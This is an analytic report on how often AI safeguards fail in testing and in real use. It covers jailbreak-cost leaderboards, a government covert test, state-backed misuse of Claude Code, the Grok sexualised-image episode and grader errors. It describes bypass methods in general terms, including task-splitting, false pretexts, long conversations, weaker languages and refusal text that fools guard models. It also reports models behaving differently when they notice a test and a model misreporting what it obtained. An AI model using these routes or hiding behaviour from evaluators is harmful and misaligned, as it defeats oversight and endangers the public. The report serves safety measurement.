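The expert's choices worked far more often than random ones. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random combinations. The headline price therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know which techniques work, and an experienced attacker would pay less.

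The two prices at the bottom of the table are lower bounds on what an attacker would probably have to spend to find a jailbreak, if one exists among combinations of this kind. FAR.AI found none, so it calculated the bounds using the rule of three. With its formula, twice as many failed combinations would have roughly doubled the figure, so the $14,200 largely reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. It would also be a modest sum for a serious attacker, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow the novice in their safety case.

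The $58 figure isn't firm either. FAR.AI calculated its headline prices by dividing what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok's weakest field, cyber. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those FAR.AI found may be near-copies of each other. A second method in the technical report accounts for both points. It puts the cost in the same field at $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before testing them in full, and $954 for one who skips the screening.

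The second method even reverses the order of the fields. Cyber, the cheapest field for breaking Grok in the announcement, becomes the most expensive of the four in which FAR.AI found anything. The order of the models stays the same under every method the researchers tried, with Grok cheapest to break, Gemini next and the other two unbroken. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence of which models are easier to break but poor evidence of how much breaking them costs.

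These figures include only the fees for using the models, not the attacker's time or the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they were too expensive to run at this scale, although such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The result for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore covers only cheap, fixed attacks, not what a determined expert could do.

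Biology stands apart in these results because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it against any of the four models, not even Grok. One likely reason is that the companies filter biology requests more heavily than others. When FAR.AI sent its biology requests without any jailbreak, all four services blocked at least 80% of them before the model produced any output. Gemini's service blocked none of the explosives requests at that stage.

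The grading may be another reason. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was harmful. People who checked 600 answers found that the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses are probably uneven, since FAR.AI did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, a jailbreak has to work on more than 75% of requests to reach the threshold, and the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

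### A covert test by the US government

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, tested chatbots without telling the companies that make them. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the test, and the office published it on 18 November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the investigators picked the publicly available consumer versions of the four most-used chatbots as of April: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

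All four chatbots refused at first, but GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on each and had usable information in under 12 hours of testing per platform. After consulting experts, GAO judged the resulting attack plans "largely viable", though for safety reasons the investigators didn't try out every instruction. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports mistakes in the plans, such as inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that didn't match the intended event. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

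MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. That makes the test realistic, since an attacker would do the same, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed. OpenAI raised this objection. GAO replied by pointing to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had eventually given information that could be used in an attack.

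Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. The test therefore shows that the safeguards failed but does not measure how much harm those failures would add.

Each chatbot went through one test, GAO's Kevin Walsh explains in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO accepted Anthropic's point that so few trials have no statistical weight and can't support a comparison between platforms. The testers succeeded with all four chatbots, but a team that beats a typical chatbot slightly less than half the time would still do that about once in 20. Even one success is enough to show that skilled people can, within a day or two, beat the safeguards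 on products that millions use.

The companies' main reply was that the tests were out of date. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had tested an older ChatGPT and that the company's GPT-6 models were considerably safer. OpenAI had rerun the requests behind 325 of the answers on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The rerun was also an easier test than the original, because investigators had shaped their requests around the old model's replies and would have tried something else if Astra had refused.

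Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI also pointed to improvements since the spring. Account monitoring did little during the testing. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

GAO's 12 hours and the 30 hours behind the one weakness in Anthropic's newest filters are times for different tasks. GAO's investigators needed enough material for one plan, in a field of their choosing, and could fill gaps from elsewhere. Anthropic's testers needed a single method that got detailed answers to at least six of eight set questions. The filters in Anthropic's tests were also trained on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a plan for a bomb or an attack on the grid may not involve those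 subjects. So the Claude result in GAO's test is compatible with Anthropic's own figures.

The number of universal jailbreaks also depends on how the term is defined. Sharma, Tong and colleagues define one as a method that works on the "vast majority" of requests in a field, but their bounty required answers to all ten questions. Cunningham and colleagues required answers to all eight of theirs, while FAR.AI requires success on 75% of 72 requests. By a 75% standard, all 13 serious weaknesses in Anthropic's oldest filters might have counted as universal, instead of four, because each worked on at least six of eight questions. But FAR.AI's requests are more numerous and varied, so succeeding on 75% of them may be harder than succeeding on six of eight.

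Testers also differ in what they count as an answer. Anthropic's graders require half the detail that the same model would give without safeguards. FAR.AI's graders look for at least half of a list of harmful elements, and nobody checks whether those elements are correct. That could matter because a jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. FAR.AI doubts that this loss offers much protection, citing newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

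Converting hours into dollars doesn't make Anthropic's result comparable with FAR.AI's prices either, because those prices exclude labour. If a skilled tester's time is worth $100 an hour, the 30 hours behind the weakness in Anthropic's newest filters cost $3,000, which would put the filters between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on FAR.AI's list. But the testers spent 1,736 hours in total, worth about $174,000, to find that one weakness, and an attacker can't know beforehand that he will be the one who succeeds.

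Each unit of measurement suits a different kind of attacker. A percentage measured on recorded jailbreaks describes somebody who copies a method from the internet and gives up if it fails. A dollar figure describes somebody who leaves good attack software running. Hours describe a person who learns from refusals. A safety case needs hours, because its central curve shows the chance of success after a given time. Anthropic's bounty comes closest to supplying that curve, but it found one weakness in 1,736 hours, which gives only one point on the curve.

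## How often do safeguards fail in real use?

A safeguard's failure rate is much harder to work out after release than in testing. Testers know how many harmful requests they sent. The company that runs a chatbot keeps records of its conversations, but the harmful requests in them aren't labelled, and people planning a crime try to make their requests look ordinary. Most published figures give only part of the rate, either the number of people at risk or the number of failures that somebody noticed.

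### Users in distress

Some of the most detailed figures concern people who aren't trying to get past the safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of depending heavily on the chatbot, and reported how much better GPT-5 responded after retraining. In the table, which draws on that report, a bad answer is one that doesn't fully match OpenAI's own guidance for the model's responses.

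| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Fall in the rate of bad answers in real use | Good answers in a hard test, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 50%, then 97% |

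The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which applied the shares to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the shares have stayed the same, a billion weekly users would mean 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users change. The groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

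Signs this rare are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and a detector finds all of them but also flags 0.1% of everybody else. It would report about 0.15%, three times the true share. A detector can also undercount, because it misses people who never mention their plans. OpenAI's post doesn't give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct for either problem.

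To work out how often ChatGPT failed these users at risk of suicide, we would need both an accurate count of them and the share of their conversations that got a bad answer. OpenAI published only that retraining cut this share by 65%. That would bring a hypothetical starting rate of 10% down to 3.5%, or one of 1% down to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people had one conversation each, they would get 42,000 bad answers a week after the retraining in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

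The test scores in the last column can't fill this gap because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw bad answers, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the 9% error rate on the suicide test by 1.2 million people gives an estimate of 108,000 people receiving bad answers, which is probably far too high. The scores are more useful for comparing versions of the model. Before the update, GPT-5 gave a bad answer in nearly three out of four hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, so the retraining corrected a large weakness in a model that the public was already using.

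OpenAI wrote the guidance, built the detector and ran the automated grading. Clinicians provided a partial outside check by comparing the retrained model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model. They found 39% fewer bad answers on mental health problems, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These improvements are smaller than those in the automated tests, but they were measured against a different model, so the figures don't contradict each other. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of the answers. Because they disagreed on about a quarter, the automated grader's score of 91% partly depends on whose judgement it follows.

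Lawsuits over deaths have revealed some safeguard failures, but lawsuits are filed only after harm has occurred, so they can't be used to count all failures.

### Attackers whom the companies caught

Information about hostile users comes mainly from threat reports, in which a developer describes misuse that it found and stopped. The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The first targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the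 targets and approved the main steps.

Refusal training failed first. The operators lied about who they were and what the work was for, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic doesn't say whether its filters blocked any of the requests, but it improved its cyber classifiers afterwards, which suggests they had missed at least some. At the attack's peak, Claude was handling several operations per second. Account monitoring worked, but only after the attack had gone on long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic gives no starting date, so the length of the delay is unknown. After detecting the attack, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

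Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. These errors probably reduced the damage, but they are not a safeguard, and they offer less protection as models become more accurate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case exposed a weakness in account monitoring. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, got hold of a victim's access keys for AI services, which work like passwords and let software send requests to a model. They used one stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and continued their attack on a nonprofit organisation. Requests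 sent with a stolen key look as if they come from an existing customer, which probably makes them harder to spot. Identity checks on new accounts don't help because the attacker doesn't need to open an account.

Another operation in the same report used AI to evade protections outside the chatbot. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents altered it until it went undetected. Antivirus programs and similar tools are later layers of defence, but the attackers used the chatbot to get past them, so the layers did not fail independently.

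Attackers don't have to be governments or experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with AI, which locks victims' files until they pay. The model probably helped this person more than it would have helped a trained spy, who could have done much of the work without it.

### Why caught cases give no failure rate

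The failure rate of safeguards is the share of harmful requests that got help instead of being stopped. An AI company's threat reports describe some of the requests that got help, selected from those the company later discovered. The reports leave out the requests that were stopped, and nobody knows how many requests got help without the company discovering them.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts that received harmful help. If its monitoring finds half of all such accounts, 2,000 accounts received help. If it finds 5%, 20,000 did. The company would report 1,000 bans in both cases. If it bans 2,000 accounts the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the monitoring may have improved.

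This uncertainty also affects the largest published collection of Anthropic's cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to classify. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 for how worrying it was. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more, but they accept that better detection may explain some of the increase.

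The score doesn't fit into the formula for added harm either. That formula multiplies its terms, so the result is zero if any term is zero, whereas Guru and colleagues add points for the kind of user, the model's contribution and the possible impact. They chose addition so that someone who had built working malware would score highly even without a known victim. They state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

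Caught cases are also likely to differ from missed ones. Monitoring detected the Chinese campaign because it was so persistent, and 80% of the 832 accounts had misused Claude Code, which suits long, automated work. A person who asks three careful questions about a poison and then stops leaves much less to detect. Threat reports may therefore mostly cover the busiest attackers.

For the same reason, a low count is weak evidence of safety. Apart from one case of distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities), none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their activity better. The rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate, because nobody knows how many people tried. OpenAI's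 and Google's threat reports have the same limitation.

### The images made with Grok

In one case, outsiders could count a chatbot's harmful outputs because it published them. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), to undress people in photographs. They needed only a photo and a short instruction. At the peak, in early January, people used Grok this way thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

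The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of the chatbot Grok's image posts on X, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The posts covered nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, and used AI to help label them. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 showed children. The two totals are compatible because the second covers more days and more kinds of people.

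With a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would move the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. Labelling mistakes could matter much more, since an error of five percentage points would change the total by 230,000. The estimate for children is less certain because it must rest on about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any doubt about a person's apparent age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of that range.

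The 65% is the share of finished images that were sexualised. It is not a miss rate, because the sample excludes requests that Grok refused. The sample also can't show whether the person in each picture had consented, and it leaves out images that people made in the separate Grok app and never posted.

These images are weak evidence of how well a good filter works, because Grok's safeguards were apparently weak or missing. Vergnolle argues that the company removed them or never built them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The episode does show what happens when a harmful answer needs no further work to cause harm. A criminal with instructions for a bomb still has to build it, but a sexualised image harms the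 person in it as soon as it is public. The New York Times reported that the burst of images exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites, which suggests that Grok added a great deal to what people were already making with other tools.

### What changed, and what regulators did

X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, 16 days after the start of the nonprofit's sample. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. In an October 2026 statement, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, says that SpaceXAI then blocked the app's users from making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing, and later kept people in Britain from making pornographic content with it. However, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people,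 even when the user said that those people had not consented. This shows that some requests still got through, but not how many.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether the images broke their laws. Some countries also banned Grok, and OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) records that some of these bans ended after the company added safety measures. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details.

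Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Nine months later it had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. It had no power over images that people made in the separate app, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. During the investigation, Ofcom also happened to discover that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X changed its service as a result.

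The European Commission opened its own case two weeks after Ofcom, announcing in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The Act requires very large platforms to assess such risks themselves. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December 2026. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two fines so far under the Act, including one that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, before it opened the Grok case. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that a new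 rule will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones.

### Who holds the missing totals

Companies that host chatbots have most of the data needed to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI can clearly count bad answers in real conversations, because it reported how far their rate had fallen. If companies published the rate itself, along with their detectors' error rates, outsiders could estimate how many users at risk still get bad answers. Publishing these figures might also lead to bad press and lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to publish improvements instead.

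Independent researchers mostly have to work with public material, and even that can be difficult. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. A covert test, like the one by the US Government Accountability Office, needs no permission, but it covers only the testers' own requests, so it can't show what other people ask for or what answers they get.

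Regulators have stronger tools, such as Ofcom's power to fine companies that don't answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a further check planned for February and March 2026, in which Ofcom's researchers would use accounts and devices controlled by Ofcom. Ofcom's October statement on the investigation contains no failure rate from this work.

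A regulator can obtain failure figures that include the total number of cases if it tries. X promised Ofcom that it would review, within 48 hours, at least 85% of the suspected terrorist and hate content that British users report. It now sends Ofcom quarterly figures, which Ofcom plans to check against its own tests. The percentage is meaningful because the total is known, but it measures how quickly X reviews reports, not whether its decisions are right. Ofcom still has concerns about how well X removes the illegal material.

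Very rare failures would be hard to count even with full access to the records. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous help that monitoring has missed. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations to be fairly sure of finding a single case. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take around 100 cases, which means reading about ten million conversations. Only an automated grader could read that many, and one that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real cases. People would then have to check all the flagged conversations, which are private.

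When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has any records for a regulator to inspect.

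## Why do test results and real use differ?

Companies rarely publish failure rates from real use, so researchers usually can't compare them with test scores. Instead, they can run the same model twice and change one condition that differs between tests and ordinary use, such as the length of the conversation. Most of these experiments suggest that tests make safeguards look stronger than they are, but testing a model without its product's filters makes them look weaker.

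### Long conversations

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and grade the reply. Real conversations often run to tens or hundreds of rounds, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

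Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how often models reply safely when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful goal. They tested three open-weight models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played the user, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The first reply was safe 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st.

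A persistent user needs only one unsafe reply, and these figures understate how many conversations contained one. In the weakest case, 15% of the 51st replies were safe, so at least 85% of the conversations had contained an unsafe reply by then. In the strongest case, at least 56% had.

The simulated user's messages generally became milder while the replies got worse, which suggests that the replies depend on the earlier conversation and not just the latest message. But a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a mild follow-up question, and the classifier may have judged replies more harshly because of the surrounding conversation. Salmani and Lewis tested only two requests, on models without filters, and describe the study as a proof of concept.

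People in distress can have very long conversations without trying to wear a model down. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories from 18 people who reported delusions and other psychological harm linked to chatbots. It replayed excerpts of up to 20 messages to current models and scored the next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the 350 messages before the excerpt were included. Only conversations with that many earlier messages could be used in the longer test, so some of the rise may come from the difference in conversations.

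An extra 100 messages in a conversation made replies that fed delusions about four percentage points more common, and replies that discouraged harm about four points less common. The extra messages had no clear effect on how often a model actively helped with harm.

OpenAI has since claimed that the updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, The Decoder reported in October 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% on tests designed to be hard. Taken literally, this means the earlier rate was at most 67%, since a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. Either the second test was much harder than the first, or the models had got worse in between. OpenAI gave no starting rate, and the improvement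 for conversations about harming others was 16%.

The same update gives ChatGPT short notes about warning signs from a user's earlier chats, since the sign and the dangerous request may come in separate conversations. A test that starts every conversation with no history can't detect a failure to connect the two. Grading replies one by one can also miss harm. *AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that individually harmless replies can reinforce a delusion over many exchanges.

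### Uneven protection

The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models, with one taking 10 minutes of an expert's time and the other just over seven hours. Both figures are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies about his team's work at the Institute, describes a similar gap within a single model. Finding a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

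Protection can vary between fields because developers build some filters for one field only, and because a field with few honest uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Protection can also be patchy within a field, and the Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer can therefore accurately report strong protection against biological weapons while users post harmful answers on other subjects.

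These gaps don't close automatically as models become more capable. In a public competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes most of the progress to what companies invest in protecting particular fields.

Estimating risk therefore requires measuring the chance of getting through separately for each field. The five-hour figure is right for someone trying to make biological weapons, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk of fraud or harassment, which far more people are likely to attempt.

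### Opponents who adapt

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models in two ways. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, then ran conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The work comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in alarming results. These are the attack success rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Fixed single prompts | Attacker who adapts |
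|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 performed almost equally on fixed prompts, but an attacker who adapted succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude. Nova 2 Lite did badly on fixed prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models against the adapting attacker.

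The Amazon results are odd, because an attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't. This is probably because the two tests used different material. Cisco's team chose the single prompts partly because they were known to work, and counted individual attacks within a conversation, not whole conversations. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both adaptation and the different prompts. I wouldn't attribute GPT-5.4's ninefold rise to persistence alone, but the change in the order of the models is hard to dismiss.

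Attackers also keep adapting after a test ends. Davies reports that over two years, every time defenders improved, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. A test score can therefore go out of date even if the product doesn't change.

### Languages and settings

A filter may handle fewer languages than the model it protects. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack for this reason, if its filters don't improve too. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested chatbots in long mental health conversations and found that their safeguards failed in different ways and at different points in English and Chinese.

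Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of harmful requests in English and on 20% in a language that its training data barely covered. If 5% of harmful requests are in that language, the average failure rate is about 2%. That average is reasonable for people who write in whatever language they normally speak. But someone trying to get past the safeguard can choose the weaker language, so the rate for him is closer to 20%. He can't exploit uneven protection between subjects in the same way, because weak protection against fraud doesn't help someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

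A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. The two Grok rows in the table are for the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, and turning reasoning on halved the adapting attacker's success rate. A business that builds a product on the model may change such a setting to save money or time, without knowing that the published safety result no longer applies.

Moore and colleagues found another gap between how a model behaves in testing and how it behaves in a product. In the original conversations, where most replies came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of the replies they scored showed delusional behaviour. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same chat histories, the figure was 50.3%. They had picked harmful conversations, so a rerun would look better by chance alone. But the original product may also have had hidden instructions or a memory of earlier chats that the rerun lacked,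 in which case the rerun understates the problem.

### Graders and filters that err

Most large tests use a model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and many products use the same kind of model as an output classifier. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these guard models classify answers as safe because they contain refusal wording. In one widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful", so the set gave models no training signal to judge an answer's content separately from its refusal wording.

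In one study, researchers added a sentence of refusal to answers that people had labelled harmful, without changing the harmful content, and ran nine guard models on both versions. The worst affected guard originally caught 67% of the harmful answers. With a refusal at the start, it relabelled up to 37.7% of all the harmful answers as harmless, compared with 0.7% when the added sentence was neutral. It still caught about 30% whichever refusal they used. Two guards whose training data included more varied safe answers were barely affected. Across seven guards, suppressing a small set of internal components cut the average share of answers relabelled from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining.

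An error like this does more damage when the same guard serves as both the filter and the grader. The grader then marks the answers that the filter missed as safe, so the test shows no failure.

Testers can correct for a grader's mistakes if they know how often it makes them:

*true failure rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)*

FAR.AI's graders have a false alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%, so a measured failure rate of 20% means a true rate of about 24%. A measured rate of 2% could consist entirely of false alarms. Correcting measured rates this way works only if the graders err about as often on new answers as on the ones that people checked, which is doubtful when an attacker produces unfamiliar kinds of answer.

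### Models that notice the test

If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate in real use. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The Institute doesn't say whether those models refused more often. Its search relied on what the models wrote, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

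The more often a model recognises tests, the more the results understate its real failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 5% of harmful requests in real use and on none when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will measure 4.5%, which is close to the real rate. If it recognises nine in ten, they will measure 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate.

Realistic test material helps, but it is hard to make. Even Moore and colleagues, who used real conversations, warn that their anonymised names may have looked out of place and revealed that the conversations were a test. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations should leave fewer such clues, but only a company with such conversations can use it.

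### Tests that leave out the filters

Many published jailbreak results come from tests on a bare model, without the filters that a hosted product adds. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published attacks against seven models, then checked whether six filters would have caught them. One attack succeeded 98% of the time against a bare open-weight model, but Meta's Llama Guard filter let through only 8% of the attempts. Someone who saw only the first number would greatly overestimate the danger of the complete system.

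The choice of filter made a large difference. Another attack succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o without a filter. OpenAI's moderation filter let 41% of those attempts through, and Llama Guard let through 13%. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack can be detected by at least one filter, but developers have to choose a filter before they see the attack. One of the strongest filters in the study also flagged every harmless prompt, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

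Most of these attacks were also designed to beat the model, not the filters. Attackers who know about the filters will try to beat them too, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The correction is therefore large for someone copying an old jailbreak and probably much smaller for an expert. It doesn't apply to GAO's covert test, which used the public products, or to an open-weight model run without filters.

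Tests can also overstate the danger by counting poor answers as successes. Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. However, the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. These findings are compatible because the Institute's experts search for jailbreaks that preserve accuracy, while a casual attacker uses whatever he can find. The loss of accuracy therefore gives some protection against casual attackers but not much against experts.

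### What better testing can fix

Some of these problems are mainly a matter of money and effort. A developer can test the complete product instead of the bare model, report each field separately, and have people check a sample of the grader's decisions. It can also test long conversations, but only a sample of them, because there are too many to test them all. When Salmani and Lewis allowed two alternative replies at each step, there were 2,048 possible conversations after 11 steps. After 101 steps there would be about 2.5 million trillion trillion.

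Languages and settings are harder to test because the combinations multiply. Ten fields, 50 languages, four conversation lengths and three settings make 6,000 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each would take 300 trials without a failure, or 1.8 million trials in all. Software can run that many and human experts can't, but software is worse at adapting.

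Better tests can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, but testers can't be sure they have succeeded, because a model may notice without showing it. Tests before release also can't include attacks that people invent later, or show how many people will choose the language or setting where the safeguards are weakest. Developers can learn about these attacks and choices only by continuing to test after release and comparing the results with what their monitoring finds.

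## Why not make the filters stricter?

A developer that learns its filters miss too many harmful requests can make them stricter immediately. A filter scores how harmful each request looks and blocks those above a threshold that the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones that look similar. Training a better filter can reduce both errors, but with any given filter the developer can only reduce one error by increasing the other, so the residual risk depends partly on the threshold the developer picks.

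### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. If it receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, it stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. This happens because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is low. If 10,000 of the requests were harmful, about two-thirds of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

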